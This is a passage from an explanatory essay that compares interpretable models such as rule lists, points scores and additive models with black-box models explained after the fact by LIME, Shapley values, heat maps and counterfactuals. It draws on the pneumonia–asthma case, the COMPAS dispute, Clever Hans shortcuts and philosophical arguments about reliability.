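| 4 | Otherwise | No arrest |

Suppose a woman is 22 and has three prior offences. The first rule does not apply to her, because she is neither male nor under 21. The second does, so the model predicts arrest and the remaining rules don't matter. If one of the offences belongs to somebody else with the same name, she still has two, and correcting the record won't change the prediction. If two of them belong to somebody else, correcting the record changes the prediction to no arrest. She can work all this out in the courtroom. She can also see that the prediction will change when she turns 24, provided she has no further offences.

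### A points score

A scoring system adds up a few whole numbers. Doctors have designed hundreds of them by hand, but a program can also choose the items and points from data. Rudin gives an example that a program called RiskSLIM produced to predict arrest within three years of release from prison. A person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for a longer arrest record, one for prior arrests under local ordinances, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. Anyone aged 40 or over loses a point. The total corresponds to a risk:

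| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A man who leaves prison at 22 with two ordinary prior arrests has 2 points and a 73.1 per cent risk of arrest. With the same record he would have 1 point at 30 and none at 45. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, think a judge could memorise models of this kind and apply them without a calculator.

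Rudin reports that rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression tends to give inaccurate scores. RiskSLIM restricts the weights to whole numbers between −10 and 10 from the start, and it penalises each item it includes.

### A sum of curves

A points score treats everyone between 25 and 39 alike. A generalised additive model lets the effect of age follow a curve instead:

*y* = *b* + *f₁*(*x₁*) + *f₂*(*x₂*) + … + *fₙ*(*xₙ*)

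Here *b* is a baseline, and each function *f* depends on a single input, so we can graph it. To find a person's prediction, we read one value off each graph and add them to *b*. If *y* is a risk score, the formula 1/(1 + *e*^(−*y*)) turns it into a probability.

For example, in a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, a baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a 10 per cent risk. The age curve contributes −0.27 for a patient of 40 and about +0.35 for a patient of 86. If each patient's other contributions add up to zero, their risks are about 8 and 14 per cent, and the age curve accounts for the whole difference.

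Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, point out that most real relationships don't split neatly into one curve per input. In the loan network, for example, raising income from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the score of an applicant without debt but subtracts 3 from the score of an applicant with a debt of 1, so no single curve for income can describe both effects. Modellers can add a term that depends on two inputs together and draw it as a coloured map. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly, and people would struggle to read a term that depends on five inputs.

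The curves can be complicated to compute. In *Neural Additive Models* (2020), each curve comes from a separate neural network that receives one input. Readers don't need to follow the network's weights, because the graph shows everything the network does with that input.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the mid-1990s project behind the best-known argument for readable models. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Outpatient care is cheaper, and it is safer for people who are not very ill.

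The researchers compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one dataset the neural networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On another the networks led by about 0.02. The project team nevertheless rejected the networks as too risky for real patients and used logistic regression.

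The reason was a rule found by a different method, which was less accurate than the networks but produced if-then rules that people could read. According to the rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept them alive.

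Nobody had found this pattern inside the networks, but the researchers inferred that the networks must have learned it, since they had trained on similar records and were better at picking up patterns. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma column or retraining without asthmatic patients. They worried about similar patterns that they did not know about. If pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, for instance, a network might recommend sending them home, and nobody would notice. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative weight, which the researchers could set to zero or make positive.

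Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom about 11 per cent died. They trained additive models on 46 items of information about each patient and tested them on patients left out of training. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.843, an additive model 0.854, and an additive model with ten extra terms for pairs of inputs 0.858. Two methods that combine many decision trees, which people cannot easily read, scored 0.846 and 0.849, between logistic regression and the additive models. The gaps are small, but the additive models did at least as well as the tree-based methods on this dataset.

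The new model's graphs clearly showed the asthma pattern. They also showed two patterns that the earlier project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no values in that range. The hospitals had recorded normal heart rates as zero.

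An accuracy score would not have revealed the asthma problem. Asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care and survived, so a model gained accuracy by rating their risk as low. This strongly supports Rudin's view that people need to look inside a model before relying on it, but it is weaker evidence that looking will be enough. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, and they might have missed a false pattern that sounded plausible.

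Finding the fault also doesn't reveal the right value. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing additive models, flattens the asthma curve so that asthmatic patients count as average. It calls this change conservative because their real risk may be above average. The data cannot show how far above, because nearly all the asthmatics in it received intensive treatment, and doctors cannot withhold treatment to find out. *Neural Additive Models* similarly notes that its graphs show exactly how the model predicts, but not what would happen if doctors treated a patient differently.

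Choosing logistic regression also carried a risk. Its AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the neural networks, so it would more often have rated a patient who was about to die as safer than one who would survive. We can't tell from these figures whether that would have led to more deaths than the networks' unknown faults.

### COMPAS and the dispute about race

COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), keeps it secret, whereas the pneumonia networks were too complicated to read. The company based COMPAS on expert knowledge and surveys rather than machine learning. Court or prison staff fill in a 137-item questionnaire, and the program turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. According to its documentation, it weights and adds up two age variables and several subscales, such as one for history of violence and one for education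 and work, but the weights are not public.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. According to *Reprogramming Fairness* (Humerick, 2020), the company behind COMPAS replied that its predictions were accurate regardless of race. ProPublica's evidence came from Broward County, where the score's error rates differed between black and white defendants. Black defendants also received higher scores in a regression that controlled for age, sex and criminal history.

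Rudin treats ProPublica's regression as a surrogate model that misled its makers. ProPublica could not see the COMPAS formula, so it fitted a simple model to the scores and assumed that COMPAS used the same inputs. The model also assumed that the score falls by the same amount with each year of age. Rudin and colleagues tested this by plotting scores against age and looking at the lowest score for each age. Most people with these scores had no criminal history, so little besides age should have affected their scores. If the assumption were right, the lowest scores would lie on a straight line. Instead, they fall by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 up to 50, and by 0.021 after that.

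This matters because black defendants in the county tended to be younger than white ones. A regression that forces a straight line through the bend sets the scores of the youngest defendants too low, and a term for race can make up the difference. When Rudin and colleagues removed the bent age effect and tried to predict the rest of the score, information about race hardly helped, reducing the typical error from 0.533 to 0.524 with one method. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are accounted for. They also showed that a model that uses only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure of error rates.

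Rudin's group admits that its reconstruction of COMPAS is also partly guesswork, because it had none of the 22 answers about education, work and substance abuse. Once the group had accounted for age, criminal history explained surprisingly little of the rest of the score. COMPAS may therefore depend heavily on questions that many people would not want a court to consider, such as how hard someone finds it to get a job that pays more than the minimum wage. Two other researchers, Jackson and Mendoza, objected in 2020 that the group was wrong to read the published formula as the exact calculation. The group replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that the documentation gives an equation, and that other readers could easily make the same "error".

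So specialists spent years arguing about whether a formula's score changes linearly with age, which its owner could have settled quickly by publishing the formula. People would still have had to decide which differences in error rates are unfair and to check the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's two-year files included defendants observed for less than two years only if they had reoffended, which made reoffending look more common than it was. A model trained on those files will reproduce the mistake, and readers won't be able to see it in the model's rules, however short they are.

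### Typing errors

Rudin also objects that COMPAS needs too much information. She counts more than 130 inputs, which people enter by hand. If each entry has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a form contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent.

That figure assumes a 1 per cent error rate, and many errors would barely change the result. Rudin and colleagues themselves report that, according to the documentation, each of the two reoffending scores uses only 26 items and two ages. At the same error rate, about a quarter of people would have a mistake in the inputs to a given score, compared with 3 per cent for the rule list, which needs only age, sex and number of prior offences.

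A prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after someone entered incorrect information on his COMPAS form. He noticed the mistake only afterwards and could not get the decision changed, because he could not show that the error had affected his score. To show that, he needed the formula as well as his own data. With a public points score, he could have corrected the item and added up the points again.

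Simple models don't prevent data entry errors. In California, someone entered a defendant's criminal history incorrectly into a fairly simple scoring system, which made him look less dangerous than he was. He was released before trial and killed a bystander. But a short form gives other people a better chance of finding the mistake in time.

It also helps to know what a score leaves out. COMPAS ignores the current charge, so a man with no earlier offences received the lowest possible score even though he was accused of kidnapping. Judges are supposed to consider the charge separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

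### What Rudin asks for

Rudin reports that the three-rule list is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. But the list is free, and it is hard to see how a company could charge for it. A firm that sells predictions from a secret model earns money from each licence, and if a wrong score leads to a longer prison sentence, the defendant bears the harm. Rudin therefore doubts that the market will replace black-box models by itself.

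Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Even the stricter rule would let hospitals use a network that predicts better, although Rudin says she has not yet come across a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box. She also accepts that readable models take more work, and that many organisations have no one trained to build them.

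### Long models and unjust rules

Older methods that build a model by adding one rule at a time may end up with 200 conditions where five would do, and few people could follow a list that long. Caruana and colleagues had a similar problem with an additive model that predicted which patients would have to return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, too many to examine one by one, so they looked at the six that contributed most to the risk of each of three patients. This told them a good deal about those patients, but it is unlikely to reveal a pattern like the asthma rule if the pattern affects only other patients. Shorter models are easier to read, but Burkart and Huber mention that a very simple one can misrepresent the relationship between the inputs and the outcome.

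Images are harder still, because people can't make sense of a short list of pixels. Rudin's group has built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical sparrow, and adding up the similarities. These comparisons determine the result, so they are not just an explanation added afterwards. But the network also learns what counts as similar, and a person looking at the two heads can only guess why their similarity score is high.

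Rules that everyone can read may also be unjust. One of the first scoring systems for parole, which the sociologist Ernest Burgess designed in 1928, added points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". The CORELS list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man who has never committed an offence, but not for a 19-year-old woman who has committed three. Anyone can see this from the table, while defendants can't check COMPAS in this way. But CORELS chooses a list only by its errors and length, so a court that doesn't want to judge young men by their sex has to remove the first rule itself.

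## The case for keeping the accurate model and explaining its outputs

Rudin's advice is easiest to follow when the data come in columns such as age or income. A hospital that wants a computer to find disease in X-rays has only pixels, and may find that only a neural network works well. Many researchers therefore recommend keeping the most accurate model for the predictions and using a separate method to explain them in a form that suits the person asking. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that most explainable AI techniques work this way, but warn that such explanations may not follow the model's true reasons.

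Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argue in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) that an explanation method should work on any model, because many of the best models are not interpretable and nobody knows what future ones will look like. Burkart and Huber repeat the same group's view that insisting on interpretable models reduces accuracy, flexibility and ease of use. Rudin disputes the loss of accuracy for tabular data. The argument about flexibility holds even if Rudin is right, since a bank that replaces its network could keep sending applicants the same kind of explanation.

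### Five routes, four of which keep the black box

Burkart and Huber distinguish five ways to make predictions understandable:

| Route | Example for a loan network | What decides on loans |
|---|---|---|
| Train an interpretable model | The bank trains a short rule list instead of a network | The rule list |
| Explain the whole black box directly | An analyst plots the network's average score against income | The network |
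| Fit a global surrogate | An analyst fits a small decision tree to all the network's decisions | The network |
| Explain one prediction directly | A program calculates how much income contributed to one applicant's score | The network |
| Fit a local surrogate | A program fits a simple formula to the network's scores for similar applicants | The network |

The plot in the second row is a partial dependence plot. To draw it, a program gives everyone on file the same income, averages the network's scores, and repeats this for other incomes. Suppose the file contains one person without debt and one with a debt of 1. At an income of 0, both score 0. At an income of 1, the debt-free person scores 2 and the other scores −3, which averages −0.5. At an income of 2, they score 1 and −4, which averages −1.5. The curve falls at each step, although the debt-free person's score rises by 2 between the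 first point and the second. A separate line for each person would show the rise, but a bank with a million customers would need a million lines.

### Fitting a surrogate

To fit a surrogate, an analyst uses the same kind of minimisation as in training, with a different target. If *b* is the black box, the analyst looks for the interpretable model *w* that makes this average as small as possible:

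$$\frac{S(w(x_1), b(x_1)) + S(w(x_2), b(x_2)) + \dots + S(w(x_m), b(x_m))}{m}$$

In training, *S* compares a prediction with the known answer, but here it compares the surrogate's output with the black box's output for the same input. A good surrogate therefore reproduces the network's mistakes too. If the network rejects a loan applicant who would have repaid, the surrogate should also reject him.

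The formula contains no known answers, so the analyst can make up applicants and have the network score them. Someone who trains a rule list on the bank's records can't do this, because nobody knows whether an invented applicant would repay.

The inputs *x₁* to *xₘ* are the training data or a similar sample for a global surrogate, and points close to one case for a local surrogate. Rudin's objection that a perfect surrogate could replace the black box applies only to the global kind. For the man with an income of 2 and no debt, and for applicants with similar incomes and debts, the formula 3 − *x₁* − 5*x₂* gives exactly the loan network's score. But for a debt-free applicant with an income of 0.5, the formula gives 2.5 and the network gives 1, so the bank could not replace the network with the formula.

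### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the best-known local surrogate, LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain how a black box classified a document, the program takes five steps:

1. It describes the document by the words it contains, even if the black box uses something less readable, such as a long list of numbers for each word.
2. It makes thousands of copies and deletes a random selection of words from each.
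3. It runs the black box on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. It selects a few words, perhaps ten, and fits a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the presence or absence of those words.

The weights in the linear model are the explanation. The sign of each weight shows whether the word counted for the class (positive) or against it (negative). For a photograph, the program divides it into patches of similar pixels and greys out patches instead of deleting words.

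If *f* is the black box, *g* the linear model and *z* a copy, the fifth step minimises the sum over all copies of

$$\pi(z)\,(f(z) - g(z))^2, \qquad \text{where } \pi(z) = e^{-D(z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

*D(z)* is the distance between the copy and the original, and *σ* determines how quickly the weight falls as this distance grows. If *σ* is 1, a copy at distance 1 has a weight of about 0.37 and one at distance 2 has a weight of about 0.02.

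For the loan network, we can sample incomes and debts directly. If all the samples lie where both hidden units are on, the fitted formula is 3 − *x₁* − 5*x₂*, so the local slope for income is −1. A slightly higher income would therefore lower this man's score.

A wider neighbourhood can change the answer. For example, if three applicants without debt have incomes of 0, 1 and 2 and scores of 0, 2 and 1, the best line through these points has a slope of about −0.7 when *σ* is 1. If all three points count equally, the slope is +0.5, and the man might conclude that he should earn more to raise his score.

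Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may be poor if the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the samples and reporting the result. The choice of units also limits the method. If a model labels brownish photographs "retro", a list of image patches cannot explain why. The calculation was practical even in 2016, when explaining one prediction of a model with 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, though explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

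Other local methods produce rules instead of weights. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Anchors, which looks for conditions that are enough to settle the prediction. For our applicant, such a rule could be "the network refuses anyone with an income above 1.5". This rule holds at every level of debt, and he can understand it without knowing what a slope is.

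### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. To explain a prediction, we treat the inputs as the players and the prediction as the payoff. We start from a baseline case, change its inputs one at a time to the applicant's values, and record how the score changes at each step. The order can matter, so we do this for every possible order and average the changes for each input.

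The man has an income of 2, no debt and a score of 1. Suppose we compare him first with someone who has no income and no debt, and then with someone who has no income and a debt of 1. Both people score 0.

| Baseline (income, debt) | Order of changes | Scores along the way | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Income first | 0, 1, 1 | +1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | Debt first | 0, 0, 1 | +1 | 0 |
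| (0, 1) | Income first | 0, −4, 1 | −4 | +5 |
| (0, 1) | Debt first | 0, 0, 1 | +1 | 0 |

Against the baseline (0, 0), income's Shapley value is +1. Against (0, 1), it is −1.5, the average of −4 and +1, and debt's is +2.5. In both cases, the two values add up to 1, the difference between the man's score and the baseline's.

Income's value changes sign because the network treats income differently for people in debt. Adding an income of 2 lowers the score by 4 for someone with a debt of 1, but raises it by 1 for someone without debt.

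In practice, programs average over many baselines, often taken from the training data. If half the people on file were (0, 0) and half were (0, 1), the average value attributed to income would be −0.25, which differs from its value under either baseline alone.

The popular program SHAP computes exact or estimated Shapley values. Burkart and Huber report that Shapley values are the only attributions of their kind that meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing input must get zero, and if a change to the model makes an input matter more, its contribution must not fall. This makes Shapley values less arbitrary than many alternatives, but someone still has to choose the baseline.

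The exact calculation also becomes slow, because 20 inputs give more than a million combinations to try. Garouani and colleagues mention a proof that computing SHAP values is intractable in general even for logistic regression, which people regard as readable.

### Heat maps

A 200 by 200 photograph has 40,000 pixels, so a list of their attributions would be too long to be useful. Programs instead colour the pixels by importance, as in the saliency maps that Rudin criticises.

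The simplest heat map uses slopes, like the −1 for income. For each pixel, the program calculates how much the network's score for "dog" would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. It can find all these slopes in a single backward pass through the network, much as it does for the weights during training. The map is brightest at the pixels where a small change would affect the score most, but these may not be the pixels that made the score high.

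Researchers have developed many variations. SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the picture and averages their maps. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the prediction among the units of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along a path from a baseline to the actual input. For our applicant, the slope for income is +2 in the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and −1 in the second half. Multiplying the average, 0.5, by his income of 2 gives 1, the same as his Shapley value against (0, 0).

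Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network to make coarser maps of the regions that mattered for a particular class. *Development and evaluation of a deep learning system for screening* applied it to a network that looks for disease in photographs of the retina. In the paper's examples, the maps mainly highlighted the patients' eyelids. After a second network removed the eyelids and other artifacts, the maps highlighted diseased areas more. A few selected examples cannot show how often the maps highlighted eyelids, but a doctor would want to know that they sometimes did.

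### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. Burkart and Huber describe a method by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who intended such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. The method searches for the input that gives the desired prediction and is closest to the person's own.

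Our applicant has a score of 1 and needs 1.5. Near his current income, the score falls by 1 for each extra unit of income, so his income would have to be 0.5 lower. An income of 1.5 gives *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5, so the score is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the network approves the loan. It would approve any income from 0.75 to 1.5, and 1.5 is the closest to his current income. At that current income, it would reject him whatever his debt.

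The nearest counterfactual depends on how we measure distance. An applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 0.125 scores 1.375. She could get a loan by reducing her debt by 0.025 or her income by 0.125. The change in debt is smaller, but Wachter and her colleagues divide each change by the typical spread of that input, so that the choice of units doesn't affect the result. If the spread is 0.05 for debt and 0.5 for income, the scaled changes are 0.5 for debt and 0.25 for income, and the program would recommend that she earn less. A good program would also offer her the option of reducing her debt, since nobody wants to be told to lower their income. Several later methods search for a range of counterfactuals, or for ones that people can realistically achieve.

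Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual, which is an important advantage over surrogates. The bank can enter an income of 1.5 and see whether the network approves. Rudin's complaint that explanations must be wrong does not apply to a counterfactual that has passed this check, though the man cannot learn from it that the network would refuse an income of 0.5.

### Three true answers for one applicant

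The bank could send its applicant any of these explanations:

| Explanation | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| "A little more income would have lowered your score." | What would a small change do? |
| "Compared with someone who has no income and no debt, your income added 1 to your score." | How did income contribute to the difference from this other person? |
| "We would have approved your loan if your income had been 1.5." | What would have changed the decision? |

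All three explanations are correct, because a debt-free applicant's score first rises with income and then falls. The first describes only the fall, the second describes the net result of the rise and fall, and the third gives the drop in income he would need to reach the cut-off.

Even a fully transparent model allows this variety of answers. We know everything about the loan network, and a bank that published its rule about income and debt could still give all three. But the bank could abuse its freedom to choose among them. It might tell the man that his income counted in his favour, which is true against one baseline, and never mention that he was over the limit. At the very least, a bank should state which question the number answers and, for Shapley values, the baseline.

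### Petals and sepals

Burkart and Huber also try these methods on the iris flowers that their example tree sorts into three species. The data give the length and width of each flower's petals and sepals (the outer leaves of the flower). One table ranks these measurements by their importance to the whole model. Another uses a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and divides its prediction for a single *setosa* flower among the measurements.

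| Measurement | Importance for the whole model | Contribution for one *setosa* flower |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Sepal width | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Petal length | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Petal width | 0.02 | 0.27 |

Burkart and Huber conclude from the first set of numbers that the sepal measurements are the most decisive. The second set reverses the order and includes a starting value of 0.36 that does not depend on any measurement. A global ranking can differ from the ranking for one flower, but the survey's two decision trees, which also cover all the flowers, use only petal measurements. In the survey's Shapley value example, the petal measurements also do the most to raise the probability of *setosa* from 0.59 to 0.73.

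Someone who saw only the first ranking would misunderstand how the trees classify a flower. Readers of the survey can notice the conflict by comparing its tables, but a loan applicant usually gets one explanation and has nothing to compare it with.

### Pictures and language

The case for post-hoc explanation is strongest where no readable model can perform the task. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind chatbots, are one example. Leonelli (2026), who opposes post-hoc explanation, admits in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree".

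Post-hoc methods can also describe a prediction in units other than those the model uses, such as patches of an image instead of pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar, which an image network had wrongly labelled "electric guitar" with a probability of 0.32. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which looks much the same on both kinds of guitar, so the mistake was understandable.

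Leonelli's concession leaves the question open, because he wants to surround the language model with something readable. In his example, an office decides who is entitled to a benefit. A language model extracts facts such as income and residency from the documents, and a Bayesian network then draws the conclusion. Experts have specified this network beforehand, as a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities. A claimant could object to a particular link. But Leonelli acknowledges that nobody has solved the translation from language into the diagram's variables, and that step still relies on a black box. If the language model misread a payslip, the claimant would need a way other than the diagram to find out.

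### One model, several readers

An organisation that separates the explanation from the model can give each person a different explanation. The refused applicant could receive the counterfactual. The credit officer could see a plot of the score against income for people without debt, and would probably ask why the score falls once income passes 1. The developer could look at Shapley values for thousands of applicants. With LIME, the bank can also choose how many inputs to mention, such as three for a busy reader or twenty for a specialist.

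Garouani and colleagues support this division, saying that counterfactuals give affected people something to act on but help developers much less. An applicant wants to know which income the network would accept. A developer who learns that this income is 1.5 still has to find out why the network has an upper limit and how to remove it.

Transparent models share this advantage. A bank can also calculate counterfactuals and Shapley values for a rule list, and show the applicant only the rule that affected him. The difference is that the full rule list remains available to anyone who doubts the summary.

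### Finding faults

As the asthma pattern showed, a model that relies on a misleading pattern can do well in tests if the test cases contain the same pattern. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that such a model's accuracy can drop sharply in a new environment, especially for minorities. Researchers call this reliance on misleading patterns the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language.

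Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It labelled 94 per cent of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. After the researchers removed many such features by hand and retrained the classifier, its accuracy on the test posts fell to 88.6 per cent. On web pages about the two subjects, however, the retrained classifier was right 69.0 per cent of the time and the original 57.3 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A developer who looked only at the original test would have chosen the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

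In a more recent study of chest X-rays, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues simulated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few patient scans were available. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025). They combined 2,597 older scans from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 from an online collection. They then used an existing model, PubMedCLIP, to turn each scan into a list of numbers, and trained a classifier on these lists to detect COVID-19.

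The classifier reached an accuracy of 88.6 per cent, averaged over people with and without the disease. It classified every older scan correctly, but in the online collection it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40 per cent of people who did not have it. To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues used a method that shows which parts of two images make a model treat them as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 patients, those parts were pieces of text printed on the scans. PubMedCLIP had matched the images by these labels, and the classifier had inherited the fault.

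The researchers' separate figures for the two sources already showed that something was wrong. But a hospital might not know where its scans came from, or might not think to divide them by source. The explanation method needed no information about sources, and it showed both what the problem was and where it was. However, this was in an experiment the researchers had set up, not in a system that hospitals were using.

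The researchers found a different fault in a program that inspects manufactured products. Heat maps showed that it responded partly to irrelevant background pixels, and further analysis traced this to very fine detail in the images. When they switched to a better method of resizing the images, which removed such detail, the program missed 26 per cent of defective products, up from 4 per cent. A factory might have made the same change without expecting harm, because it improved image quality.

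Developers cannot look at explanations for every case, so some methods help them choose which ones to examine. The *Reproducibility study* describes SpRAy, which sorts many heat maps into groups of similar ones and can expose a shortcut that affects only some of the images. An extension of LIME picks a small set of cases that together cover the inputs the model uses most. *RoentMod* creates counterfactual images. It starts with a real chest X-ray of a healthy person, generates a version with one disease added, and measures how a model's predictions for other diseases change. If the predicted probability of an unrelated disease rises, the model may be using a shortcut.

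This kind of work is the best argument for post-hoc explanation, because a developer can test an explanation before relying on it. When heat maps suggested that another image model, CLIP, recognised garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner, Kauffmann and colleagues put the logo on every picture in a test with eight kinds of truck. Accuracy fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent, which confirmed the suspicion. If the suspicion had been wrong, they would have lost little time. The loan applicant cannot run such a test, and he may spend months acting on an explanation before he learns that it was wrong.

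## The case that tested reliability is enough

Developers can test an explanation before they act on it, but they can also test the model itself. Some philosophers think testing the model matters more, because good evidence that a system works for a given task can justify relying on it, even if nobody can follow its calculations.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London bases this view on the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. For half a century they have used lithium to stabilise mood, though its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they relied on evidence that patients got better.

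Convincing theories have led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, but stopped early because these people were developing lung cancer and dying more often than the control group. London concludes that where causes in medicine are poorly understood, careful testing deserves more trust than an explanation.

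London also warns that choosing a less accurate model can lead to deaths. If a neural network finds 95 of every 100 cancers and a readable model finds 90, with equally many false alarms, a hospital that picks the readable model will miss five more cancers in every hundred. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Human judgement is not a safe fallback either, since professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to make such predictions and undervalue statistical methods, as London notes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*.

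He does not think the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data shows that models must be readable, either. A network that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk would have been right about who died under the care hospitals usually gave. The mistake would have been to use its predictions to decide who needed that care, a task nobody had tested it for.

The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug trial usually counts patients who recover or die, whereas most tests of a model count correct predictions, and a correct prediction helps a patient only if a doctor acts well on it. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability partly because the benefit to patients depends on how doctors and patients interpret the output. An aspirin tablet is also the same in every hospital, whereas the data a model receives changes when a hospital buys a new scanner.

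### Trust without transparency

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) turn the idea into a theory, which they call computational reliabilism. Their example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may believe that a dose is right because a reliable process produced it, even if they can't follow the calculation. Four kinds of evidence can show that the process is reliable:

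- Verification and validation compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis checks whether a result depends on some questionable simplification in the model.
- A track record shows where earlier systems and methods succeeded or failed.
- Experts in the field judge the system and its results.

Durán and Jongsma take this list from work on computer simulations, and say that it needs adjusting for medical AI. The theory's formal statement compares two probabilities:

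P(next results are trustworthy | the process is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | earlier good results were luck)

This is true, but it sets a low standard. A dosing system that is right 70 per cent of the time meets it when compared with one that is right half the time, yet no hospital should use either. To decide whether to use a system, a hospital also needs a minimum accuracy for the task and a comparison with its doctors working unaided.

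Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations could replace such evidence. If a second program explains the black box, a doctor needs some reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This objection is fair against a heat map that nobody has checked, but weaker against a small decision tree, because a doctor can read the tree and a developer can measure how often it agrees with the network. It does not apply to Rudin's proposal, since she wants the readable model to make the decisions. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about transparency. They write in their abstract that reliabilism does not require it, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability.

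Doboszewski and Elder defend a more cautious version of this view. Astronomers who image black holes have too little data to determine a single picture, so their programs must add assumptions. Doboszewski and Elder would trust machine learning there only where other methods can independently check the results. Given those checks, they see little need to make the method explainable. Hospitals can often check results this way, since a biopsy shows whether a suspicious patch was cancer, but it is harder for banks, which never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

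A reliable prediction also doesn't settle what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma describe a system that detects when a premature baby has a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection. Doctors can accept the same prediction and still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics at once as a precaution, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Durán and Jongsma therefore hold that doctors can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap in their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, and still see reasons for fear.

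### What people want interpretability for

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as detecting discrimination or justifying their reliance on a prediction, and that they can often achieve those goals in other ways. For example, a bank can check whether its network treats women worse by comparing the network's decisions about men and women with similar repayment records, without examining its internal workings.

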